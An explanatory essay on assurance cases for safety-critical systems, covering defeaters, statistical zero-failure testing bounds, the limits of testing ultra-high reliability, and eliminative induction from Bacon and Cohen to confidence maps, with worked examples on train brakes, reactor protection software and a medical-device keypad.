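# Enumerative and eliminative induction in assurance arguments, and the doubt that remains

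## What is an assurance argument, and why is it not a proof?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as safety, security or reliability. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Developers of nuclear plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems write assurance cases, and assessors read them to judge whether the system is fit for service. Confidence in the claim can grow through enumerative induction, as when a machine runs for years without an accident. It can also grow through eliminative induction, in which engineers rule out, one by one, the ways the claim might be false. Neither gives certainty, and much of the theory of assurance concerns the remaining doubt.

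Engineers did not always write such arguments down. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, John Rushby (2015) describes an older practice in which investigators studied accidents and industries then adopted methods to prevent a recurrence. He notes that this works for building codes but does not address new kinds of failure. Later guidelines concentrated on what developers must achieve. DO-178C, which covers software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical programs but no explicit explanation of why meeting them all should be enough. In an assurance case, the developer must supply that explanation along with the evidence.

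### A case with two hazards

The Software Engineering Institute report *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) gives a small example. The top claim is that a system is safe. Two subclaims support it, that hazard A is gone and that hazard B is gone. A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. Two items of evidence support the subclaim about A, and one supports the subclaim about B.

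Suppose the system is a train's braking system, hazard A is wet rails and hazard B is a loss of electrical power. For wet rails, the engineers might offer measurements of stopping distance on soaked track and an analysis of the controller that keeps the wheels from sliding. For the loss of power, they might offer a trial in which someone cut the supply to a moving train and the brakes came on automatically. An assessor can read the case from the top down, using "because" to link each claim to its support. The brakes are safe because neither wet rails nor a power cut makes them fail, and wet rails do not make them fail because the measurements and the analysis came out well.

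Diagrams of such cases usually leave out the inference rule, the generalisation that allows the step from the subclaims to the claim. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues took the rule to be roughly that a system is safe if no hazard remains. A year later, in *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein worded it more carefully for a case about the keypad of a medical device, limiting it to identified design errors. For the train, the rule would be that the system is safe if the engineers have dealt with all identified hazards.

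Because the rule covers only "identified" hazards, the engineers can supply its premise, but the rule may fail. Worn brake pads are not on the list, so a train with worn pads could run past a stop signal even though both subclaims are true. No list of hazards is guaranteed to be complete. Without the word "identified", the rule would be true almost by definition, but the engineers could not supply its premise, because they have dealt with only two of the possible hazards.

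### Reasoning that further information can overturn

In a deductive argument the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, and nothing that anyone later learns about Socrates can change this while the premises stand. Defeasible reasoning gives less. True premises make it rational to believe the conclusion, but the conclusion can still be false, and further information can overturn it. Goodenough and colleagues write the form like this:

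If E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

Here E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The dots are part of the formula because nobody ever has the complete set of exceptions. Each exception is a defeater, or reason for doubt.

Could engineers escape this by proving that their systems work? For part of the job they can. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, splits the question of whether a system will do what its customer wants into four claims:

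1. The requirements satisfy the customer's intent.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

A mathematical proof can link a program to its specification, or a specification to its requirements, because people can write all of these in a formal language, but it cannot link a document to what a customer had in mind or to how rails behave in November. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who spent much of his career on mathematical reasoning about programs. Jones held that whether a formal specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". Lecture slides by Rushby (2017) list more mundane obstacles: random faults, incomplete knowledge of the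 world and even of systems that people designed themselves, flawed tools, and flawed reasoning.

### Toulmin's model and three kinds of defeater

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of everyday arguments of this sort. An argument begins with a claim and the data offered for it. A warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim; people often leave it unstated, and it may need its own justification. A rebuttal is a condition that would defeat the claim. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly the speaker commits to the claim while rebuttals remain possible. In one of Toulmin's examples, as Goodenough and colleagues adapt it, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that he is a British citizen, and the warrant is that everyone born in Bermuda is a British citizen. In the braking case, the test results are data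 and the unstated inference rule is a warrant.

Later writers renamed Toulmin's rebuttals "defeaters" and sorted them by what they attack. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Goodenough and his co-authors took undermining defeaters from the work of Henry Prakken. The examples about Harry below are theirs.

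| Defeater | Target | Harry | The train's brakes | If the defeater is true, the claim is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his British citizenship | A train ran past a stop signal with its brakes fully on | False |
| Undercutting | The inference rule | Both parents were foreigners, not legally settled in Bermuda, at his birth | Worn pads are a hazard, and nobody listed them | Open |
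| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The wet-track measurements came from an older controller | Open |

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse because both cast doubt on the conclusion. If Harry renounced his citizenship and did nothing to regain it, he is not British, wherever he was born, so his renunciation is a rebutting defeater. The fact about his parents is an undercutting defeater. Under the rules that the example assumes, birth in Bermuda does not by itself make the child of such parents a citizen, so we can no longer infer Harry's citizenship from his birthplace. He may well be British anyway, since he may have lived in the United Kingdom for years and obtained citizenship by applying for it. Similarly, an assessor who hears that worn pads were left off the list learns that the case in front of her does not justify calling the brakes safe,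 even though the pads may be excellent.

For Pollock, a rebutting defeater need only be a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, whereas Goodenough and colleagues reserve the term for conditions under which the conclusion must be false. Defeaters can also be defeated themselves. *The Minister of Home Affairs and another v Barbosa*, a case before the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, concerned a man born in Bermuda in 1976 to Portuguese parents. Under the nationality law of the time, his birth there made him a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies. For a Harry of his age, having foreign parents would therefore not have defeated the inference from birthplace to citizenship.

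Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on assurance cases unfortunate. Logic separates reasoning from subject matter, so anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion. Rushby thinks Toulmin gave this up because he was thinking of contested fields such as ethics and aesthetics. He and Robin Bloomfield have since developed an alternative, Assurance 2.0, in which every reasoning step must be deductive. They argue that if the subclaims merely suggest the claim, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing. In the two-hazard case, the missing subclaim is an explicit side-claim that the engineers have identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. Evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis might support this side-claim.

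Once the side-claim is in place, the argument has the form of a proof, but its premises are still only plausible, and so is its conclusion. The doubt about worn pads has moved from the inference rule into a premise, where someone has to provide evidence against it. This makes the argument more disciplined, but it does not make the system any more certain to be safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim that it does.

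### Two kinds of induction

In his slides, Rushby uses "induction" for any argument whose evidence strongly suggests the claim without entailing it, and he regrets that the word has so many other meanings. Enumerative and eliminative induction are narrower terms, each for a particular way that evidence can support a claim without entailing it.

Suppose a braking system has stopped a train 10,000 times without failing. Concluding from this that it stops trains reliably is enumerative induction, which infers that a claim holds generally because it has held in many observed instances. More stops make the inference stronger. Eliminative induction supports a claim by ruling out, one by one, the ways in which it could be false or unsupported. The engineers of another braking system, which had made far fewer stops, used this method when they listed wet rails, worn pads and loss of power as possible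 causes of failure and tested the brakes against each until they could exclude it. The support grows with each different reason for doubt that the engineers remove.

Graydon (2016), in the NASA memorandum *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains that enumerative induction counts the tests a generalisation has passed, while eliminative induction counts the types of circumstance in which it has held. Repeating a test may show that an earlier result was wrong, but no number of repetitions shows that the generalisation holds in a new kind of circumstance. If all 10,000 stops took place on dry rails, with fresh pads and steady power, one more such stop gives no evidence that the brakes work in rain.

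The same data can serve either kind of reasoning. Suppose 900 of the 10,000 stops happened in heavy rain. Those 900 help to exclude wet rails as a cause of failure because someone asked about wet rails. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test is meaningless until somebody works out which doubt it removes. This seems too strong. Three exclusions do not rule out a cause of failure that the engineers did not think of, such as grit in a valve. The 10,000 stops still provide some evidence about it, because any such cause present during those stops did not prevent a single one. A person with no list of doubts could reasonably take some comfort from that, at least for journeys much like the ones already made.

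### Confidence and failure rates

Claims about critical systems often contain a number, such as "The brakes fail on at most one demand in 10,000", where a demand is an occasion on which the driver or the signalling system calls for the brakes. The number refers to how often the brakes fail, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of how confident anyone should be in the claim. A person's confidence should depend on the evidence and argument at hand. An assessor who has studied thorough trials may be nearly sure that the claim is true, while a colleague who has read only the manufacturer's brochure should have very little confidence in the same claim.

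Goodenough and colleagues deal with this by putting the number inside the claim. If a customer wants to know how likely a system is to be safe, the developer rewrites the top claim as "The system is safe with 99.99% probability" and then tries to remove reasons to doubt that whole claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make a similar division. They call an assessment internal when a probability of failure is part of the top claim and appears throughout the argument beneath it, and external when it concerns someone's belief that the claim is true. They suggest that the internal assessment could also cover chance in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, while the external assessment could cover ignorance about the world, such as whether a piece of evidence is conclusive.

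Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability, a person's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. For Goodenough and his colleagues, confidence depends instead on how many of the identified reasons for doubt have been eliminated, and has little or nothing to do with probability in the ordinary sense. On either account, a figure of 99.99% in a claim does not mean 99.99% confidence in the claim.

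Confidence and the claimed rate still affect each other. Evidence good enough to establish a strict claim gives even more confidence in a laxer one, so someone who doubts that the brakes fail at most once in 10,000 demands may readily accept once in 1,000. Rushby also gives a formula that joins confidence to the chance of failure. Call a system fault-free if all four of his claims hold for it. A fault-free system does not fail, so

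P(failure on a demand) = P(failure on a demand, if faulty) × (1 − P(fault-free)),

where P(fault-free) is the assessor's confidence, expressed as a subjective probability.

In Rushby's reading, early nuclear regulators in effect set P(fault-free) at zero. They therefore relied entirely on random testing, which typically had to show that the protection system failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Had they accepted that careful development and review justified 90% confidence in freedom from faults, the tests would only have had to show that a faulty system failed on fewer than one demand in 100, because 0.01 × 0.1 is also 0.001. Those tests would have cost much less. Rushby acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a full treatment has to justify assessing the two quantities separately. An assessor still needs more than the final figure, because one in 1,000 may rest entirely on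 testing, or on a test result ten times weaker combined with considerable trust in the people who designed and checked the system.

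## How much can a long run without failure show?

Enumerative induction works best when the observed instances are a random sample of the ones engineers care about. In statistical testing, engineers obtain such a sample by putting a system through many demands, in the mix it will meet in real use. They then work out from the results how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

### The zero-failure bound

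Let p be the probability that the system fails on a demand, so that it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the outcome of one demand has no influence on the next, the system succeeds twice in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and in general

P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with p = 0.001 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 1,000 demands without failing, so 1,000 successes are weak evidence that p is any lower. To limit the chance of such a lucky run to 1%, the engineers need n demands, where 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01. This gives n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9. After 4,603 demands without a failure, they can therefore claim with 99% confidence that p is below 0.001. If p were higher, a run of that length would be even less likely.

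For small p, the number of failure-free tests needed is about 4.6/p for 99% confidence and about 3/p for 95%, so a claim ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests. At 99% confidence, the train that has stopped 10,000 times without failing supports a bound of about 0.00046, or one failure in 2,200 demands. The bound many people would guess, one in 10,000, needs about 46,000 stops, because brakes that fail exactly that often still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 stops without failing.

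Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, for which the parties rounded the number of demands up from 4,603 to 5,000. Each demand was a set of sensor readings that required a shutdown, and the operating company had a simulator that could produce demands in a realistic mix. The target of 0.001 was modest because the reactor had other lines of defence, including a simple second system without software. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, also give 5,000 as the number of simulated demands for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

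"99% confidence" describes how the test performs over many uses. A system with a p of 0.001 or more would pass at most about one time in a hundred. The phrase is easy to misread as a 99% chance that a system which has passed is good. Littlewood and Wright note that a developer who keeps resubmitting the same bad system will eventually see it pass.

A probability about the system itself requires Bayesian reasoning. The assessor starts with a prior, a spread of belief over the possible values of p, and updates it on the results. Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 successes are enough for a 99% probability that p is below 0.001. The close agreement with 4,603 is reassuring, although the uniform prior is rather pessimistic, since before any test it gives the system only one chance in 1,000 of meeting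 the target.

Even then it would be wrong to treat p as 0.001. The remaining 1% of belief covers everything from 0.001 up to certain failure, and the bound alone doesn't show where in that range p might lie. Littlewood and Wright call ignoring this dangerously misleading, because a reactor's operator wants to know whether the system will handle the next year's demands without failing.

Engineers must also decide what to do if the system fails during the test. One failure in 6,636 demands would still support the 0.001 bound at 99% confidence, but a regulator is unlikely to license software with a known fault, so the developers repair it and test again. Littlewood and Wright show that requiring another 4,603 successes can be too lenient, because starting afresh ignores the earlier failure. A failure on the first demand, for example, is evidence against the software and perhaps against the people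 who wrote it. Their Bayesian rule requires a total of 6,635 demands, including those before the failure, so a failure on the first demand leaves 6,634 to go, while one on demand 4,602 leaves 2,033. The rule does not allow for the repair introducing a new fault, which would require further assumptions.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some claims are far stricter than one failure in 1,000 demands. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures of a commercial aircraft to be "extremely improbable". Rushby traces the number usually attached to this phrase, 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, to an advisory circular that offers it as an aid to engineering judgement. The underlying requirement is that nobody should expect such a failure during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites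 a calculation that, even at this rate, a critical system has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

By the zero-failure bound, showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years with one copy of the system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli worked through a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

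Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a system that has not yet failed will go on working. They assume that it fails at some constant rate λ per hour, so that it survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). They also assume an observer who starts out ignorant of λ and treats all positive values alike. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over that belief gives

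P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of surviving without failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an even chance of surviving the next 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. An even chance is too low for a system that carries passengers. A 90% chance of surviving a further year requires nine failure-free years.

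This prior arguably assumes more ignorance than anyone has about a carefully built system, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic. But replacing it helps less than one might hope. In one of their examples, an observer wants an even chance that the system will survive a million hours, but has only 1,000 hours of testing. One prior that gives this result puts the chance at 46% before the test begins, so the testing adds only four percentage points. Nearly all the confidence came from elsewhere, such as a prior belief that the system is fault-free.

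Testers can run a program faster than it will run in use, and this works for a system that receives an input once a month. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second and usually takes up most of its computer's capacity, which leaves little room to run it faster. Someone or something must also check each output, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking often takes longer than running the program.

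Another idea is to record how quickly a program improves as its developers remove faults, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the ten-hour requirement, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Improvement slows over calendar time because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

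Redundancy does not remove the need for very long tests, because versions of a program written by separate teams do not fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version and the computer goes by the majority. If each version failed on one execution in a million, and the failures were independent, at least two would fail together on only about three executions in a trillion. Engineers could then test each version for a feasible time and multiply the failure rates. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of them failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. One likely reason is that an input that is hard for one team is hard for the others too. Engineers therefore have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing one very reliable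 program.

A similar calculation applies to self-driving cars. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years.

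That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. Less serious events are easier to study because they happen more often. To show that the cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive for about two months without one.

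These totals depend on the size of the fleet. At the same pace, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks and 11 billion miles in about five years. A fleet that large could gather the evidence, but it would be more like a product launch than a trial, and the public would be sharing the road with it in the meantime. Aircraft makers have the same difficulty. According to Rushby, certification may follow about 1,000 test flights, whereas all the aircraft of one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in their working lives.

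According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding level, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The assumptions behind the number

The derivation of 4,603 holds only if the trials are independent, someone can tell a success from a failure, the system stays the same, and the tests are drawn from the operational profile, meaning the conditions and inputs the system encounters in use and how often each occurs.

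The engineers could multiply the probabilities because they assumed independence. That assumption is a reasonable idealisation for the reactor, since real demands come far apart and the protection system starts afresh after each shutdown. It is less reasonable for brakes that a crew tests 100 times in one afternoon, on the same track with the same warm pads. If the 100 stops in each batch all succeed or all fail together, 4,600 stops count as only 46 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.001 to nearly 0.1.

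Testers also need a correct way to tell whether each test succeeded, which software engineers call an oracle. For a reactor this is fairly simple, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. For many other systems, somebody has to work out the right answer. If the oracle misses half the failures at random, the bound doubles to 0.002. The problem is worse if the oracle always misses one kind of failure, such as a train stopping in time but locking and damaging its wheels, because no number of tests gives any evidence about how often that failure happens.

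The system must not change during the tests or between testing and use. Brake pads wear, and developers update software. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair could make a program less reliable by any amount. A cautious assessor counts only the successes since the last change, so a developer who releases a new version every month may never build up a long run.

The operational profile is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the engineers made all 4,603 stops on dry or wet track, and 1% of the real demands will come on ice. They have a bound of 0.001 for the other 99%. They have no evidence about ice, so for all they know the brakes always fail on it. The bound for real use is then

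0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099,

or about 0.011, eleven times the figure they hoped to claim. Further stops on dry and wet track reduce only the first term, so even a million of them would leave the bound above 0.01. Francis Bacon, who, as Graydon recounts, derided induction by simply listing positive instances, would have recognised the mistake. Yet the remedy is cheap once someone has thought of ice. By a method that Bishop and Povyakalo derive, 46 successful stops on ice would bring the bound back to about 0.001.

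Bishop and Povyakalo also consider the case where testers include a condition but misjudge how common it is. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which gives a bound of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. One class received only six tests because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands, but in use it makes up 10.2%. A system that fails on 39% of the demands in that class would still pass all six tests about one time in twenty. Multiplying 39% by 10.2% gives a new bound of 0.040, forty times the old one. With 300 extra tests on the rare class, the bound would have risen only to about 0.0022. With 300 extra tests on every class, it would have stayed at 0.001, even if the testers had misjudged any one of the shares by up to ten percentage points.

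This advice is useful when the conditions are known but their frequencies are uncertain. It does not help with a condition that nobody has named, because nobody can add tests for it. Engineers also usually cannot apply a failure rate measured in one setting to another. Littlewood and Strigini say that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that in 1993 nobody could measure the difference between two settings well enough to predict one rate from the other.

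Engineers can investigate ordinary reasons to doubt that future use will resemble the tests, such as changes of season, customers or traffic. The philosopher David Hume raised a more general doubt in the eighteenth century. Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the two are alike. We cannot prove this by logic, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature will behave differently tomorrow. We cannot prove it from experience either, since to argue that the future will resemble the past because it always has is to assume what we are trying to prove.

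Hume's problem does not change the figure of 4,603, but it does show that the calculation assumes that one fixed p governs both the tests and the years of service that follow. Neither the calculation nor more testing can justify that assumption. The same doubt applies to everything learned from experience, including the results of tests that rule out particular causes of failure, so it gives an engineer no reason to prefer another kind of inductive evidence to statistical testing.

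### Causes that nobody listed

When the tests really do come from the operational profile, statistical testing has a merit that no list of hazards can match. It can reveal a cause of failure that nobody has imagined. If grit in a valve makes the brakes fail on some fraction f of real demands, then each randomly sampled demand has the same chance f of exposing it. The probability that grit causes at least one failure during the test is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, and the formula is the same for a cause that the engineers know well. For a test of 4,603 demands it gives these figures:

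| How often the cause makes the system fail | Chance that it shows up during the test |
|---|---|
| 1 demand in 100 | Almost certain |
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 demand in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 demand in 100,000 | 4.5% |

The test also measures the combined effect of many small causes. Suppose 100 different faults each make the brakes fail on one demand in 100,000, and no two act on the same demand. An engineer working from a list would have to think of all 100 and deal with each. Together they cause a failure on one demand in 1,000, so a test of 4,603 demands has a 99% chance of producing at least one failure. If one occurs, the engineers will know that the system has missed its target, even if they hadn't thought of any of the causes.

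Frequency is not always the right weight for a cause. A cause that acts once in 100,000 demands may be the one that kills the most people, but a random sample includes it no more often than a harmless cause that is equally rare. Attackers look for the rare input that makes a system fail and supply it on purpose, so the failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how the system will fare against them. Random testing is also a very slow way to find a rare but serious cause. A fault that acts on one demand in 100,000 has a better than even chance of staying hidden through 46,000 random demands, while an engineer who suspects worn brake pads can fit a worn set and test the brakes that afternoon.

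## How does ruling out reasons for doubt build confidence?

An engineer who suspects that worn brake pads could be a problem tests the train with worn pads, rather than watching it stop another thousand times with fresh ones. If the train still stops safely, she can rule out that reason for doubt. Francis Bacon urged scientists to reason in much this way in 1620, and the engineers who now write assurance cases as records of doubt trace their method back to him.

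### Bacon's tables

Bacon's example in *Novum Organum* was the search for the "form" of heat, a property that is present wherever there is heat, absent wherever there is none, and stronger wherever the heat is stronger. He began with a table of presence, a list of very different hot things, such as the sun's rays, lightning, flames, quicklime sprinkled with water, fresh horse dung and anything rubbed hard.

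Someone who looked only at the sun, lightning and flames might conclude that heat is a kind of light. Horse dung counts against this because it is warm but does not shine. Bacon's table of absence lists the opposite kind of counterexample, things that resemble hot ones but are not hot. He limited the table to these because, he explained, a list of everything without heat would be endless. He paired the sun's rays with the moon's, which seem to carry no warmth, and red-hot bodies with rotten wood, which glows at night but stays cool. A table of degrees then compares stronger and weaker heat. An animal grows hotter with violent exercise or fever, so the form of heat must increase in it then too.

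Some entries were uncertain, and Bacon proposed experiments to settle them. Moonlight might carry heat too faint for the hand to feel, so he suggested focusing it through a burning glass onto a thermometer. Wool and feathers seemed warm, perhaps because they come from animals, because they are oily, or because they trap air. He suggested trying loose fibres of linen, which trap air but come from a plant. Examining more fleeces could not have settled the question, because every fleece comes from an animal, is oily and traps air.

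According to Graydon, Bacon also hoped to establish degrees of certainty but never worked out how. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took up that task in a series of books from 1970 onwards.

### Cohen's relevant variables

Cohen's method starts from the kinds of circumstance that have falsified generalisations before. A variable is relevant in a field if changing it falsifies at least one generalisation there. For example, a rule about birds' plumage may hold until the mating season, so anyone studying plumage should look at both mating and non-mating birds. Researchers rank the variables by how likely each is to expose a false generalisation and test them in that order.

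The tests get harder because each one includes the variations in those before it. Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, explains that the easiest is not really a test, since the researcher only looks at ordinary cases and finds no exception. Harder tests vary the most important variable, then the two most important together, and so on. For a train, this might mean ordinary stops, then stops on dry and wet rails, then stops on dry and wet rails with fresh and worn pads. The last test includes worn pads on wet rails, where brakes might fail even if they can cope with either condition alone.

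Cohen graded a generalisation's support by the hardest test it passed, and wrote the grade as i|n, for test i out of n. A generalisation that fails a harder test keeps the support from the easier tests it passed, because it still holds in the circumstances they covered.

### Von Frisch's bees

Cohen illustrated the method with the work of Karl von Frisch, a zoologist who asked early in the twentieth century whether honeybees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on a blue card and watched whether the bees came back to it. If they came back 100 times, they may have recognised the colour, but they may also have followed the card's smell, recognised its shape, or noticed that it was darker than its surroundings.

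Some arithmetic shows why repetition cannot separate these explanations. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two explanations according to how probable each one makes it:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, if colour) / P(observation, if smell).

If bees would return 95% of the time whether they go by colour or by smell, each return multiplies the odds by 1, so even 100 returns leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the experimenter instead lets the bees choose between an unscented blue card and a grey card with the original smell. If bees that go by colour choose the blue card 95% of the time, and bees that go by smell choose it 5% of the time, a single visit to the blue card multiplies the odds in favour of colour by 19.

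Von Frisch varied the smell and shape of the food source to rule out the possibility that the bees were using these cues instead of colour. He also set a blue card among a series of grey ones. With enough shades of grey, one should look the same as the blue card to a colour-blind bee, but the bees still picked out the blue card.

Repetition can still catch a fluke or a recording error. Boyle (2021) describes the usual distinction between direct replications, in which researchers copy an experiment as closely as possible, and conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a different way. Once direct replications have made von Frisch's first result trustworthy, more of them add nothing to the case for colour vision, provided that they hold everything fixed. In practice the weather and the bees vary, so a long series may rule out a rival explanation by accident. An experimenter who varies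 the smell on purpose rules one out sooner and knows which one it is.

Researchers also have to discover which variations matter. Early experiments, including some of von Frisch's, suggested that bees cannot tell a disc from a square when the patterns lie flat. If so, swapping a round card for a square one removes little doubt, because the bees could not have relied on the difference. Researchers also keep finding new variables. A century after von Frisch, Horridge (2015) investigated which of four signals from the bees' green and blue receptors they use to distinguish colours, and excluded ultraviolet light to limit the number of variables.

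### A keypad and its doubts

An assurance case concerns a particular system, whereas Cohen was mainly interested in general laws. David Schum, who wrote about evidence in court, extended Cohen's ideas to single events. In one of his examples, which Graydon summarises, a witness testifies that something happened. She might be lying, she might believe something her senses did not tell her, or she might not have seen clearly. A lawyer can investigate each doubt separately, perhaps by asking whether she was wearing her glasses, but having her repeat the story would not help much.

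Goodenough and colleagues drew on Cohen and Schum to develop eliminative argumentation, a method for writing an assurance case as a record of doubts and how they were removed. Engineers draw this record as a confidence map, which shows the claims, evidence and inference rules, along with the defeaters that could undermine each of them. The software company BlackBerry QNX reports using the technique for the 2018 certification of its operating system.

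The keypad in their example is for typing settings into a medical device. The engineers want to show that its design does not lead to mistakes, so they first ask how it could. They name three possibilities to rule out: a user might press two keys at once, different users might read a marking differently, or a single press might register twice.

The engineers claim that the markings are unambiguous, then ask what would show that this is false. Experts reviewing the design might find an ambiguous marking, or logs of people using the keypad might contain errors caused by misreading a key. A review found no ambiguities, and the logs contain no user errors.

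An ordinary assurance case might end there. On the confidence map, the engineers go on to doubt the evidence itself and what they have inferred from it:

| Evidence | New doubt | Type of defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The experts reviewed a different version of the keypad | Undermining | Removed |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Removed |
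| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Removed |
| User logs | There were too few trials to meet every situation that would expose an ambiguity | Undercutting | Removed |
| User logs | The users were atypical | Undercutting | Open |
| User logs | The conditions of use were atypical | Undercutting | Open |

The engineers answer the doubt about the review process by claiming that the process followed accepted practices for such reviews. Goodenough and colleagues count three other doubts as removed without further argument. They write the result as 4|6, or "four out of six", but are more interested in the two doubts that remain.

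Those doubts could matter a great deal. Suppose one key carries an arrow, which some nurses read as "raise the dose" and others as "go to the next screen". If everyone in the trials had trained on the same earlier model, they would all have read the arrow the same way, and the logs would contain no errors. A hospital that hires nurses who trained on other models might discover the problem in a week. The design review does not rule out such a problem, since experts can overlook something that confuses a tired newcomer. To remove the doubts, the engineers would have to show that the users and conditions in the trials resembled those on a real ward, or run new trials.

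The engineers' case for removing the doubt about whether there were enough trials looks weaker than the table suggests. If the users or conditions were atypical, even a large number of trials may have missed some of the situations that would expose an ambiguity. At most, the engineers have shown that there were enough trials for the kinds of people and conditions covered. A reviewer can see this from the map, whereas a case that only cited the logs would have given her much less to question.

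Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, works through a similar example from software. The engineers want to claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and a tool that examines the code without running it has found no errors. There are several reasons to doubt this result:

- The tool may be unable to detect some errors.
- Someone may have used it incorrectly.
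- A person checking its warnings may have overlooked a real error.
- Some of the code may have gone unexamined.

Even if the engineers remove all these doubts, the system may still fail because of its timing or because its specification was wrong. The evidence would then be trustworthy but barely relevant to the claim, and running a better tool over the same code would not change that.

Sometimes a doubt turns out to be correct. If the logs show a nurse misreading the arrow, the engineers can change the marking or narrow the claim, for example to nurses who have trained on this device. They can also look for a fault in the new evidence, since the nurse may have understood the arrow but pressed the wrong key. If none of this works, the remaining option Goodenough gives is to record the doubt and accept less confidence.

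### Does a passed test mean anything by itself?

Goodenough and colleagues hold that a test means nothing until someone knows which doubt it removes. Their most convincing example, from a 2012 report, is a program with four blocks of instructions. The engineers want to exclude "egregious" errors, which make the program fail every time it reaches the faulty instruction. A single successful run through blocks 1, 2 and 4 removes the doubts about those blocks but not the doubt about block 3. Repeating the same test removes no further doubt, while one successful run through block 3 would remove the last one. Someone who heard only that the program had passed 1,000 tests would not know whether block 3 had ever run.

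The view is less convincing when applied to statistical testing. In the same report, Goodenough and colleagues consider a claim about a failure rate that needs 15,000 successful tests. They say that 30,000 successes would not increase confidence, because the first 15,000 have already removed the doubt. But if an unacceptable system has one chance in 100 of passing 15,000 independent tests, it has only one chance in 10,000 of passing 30,000, so it is reasonable to trust a system more after the longer run.

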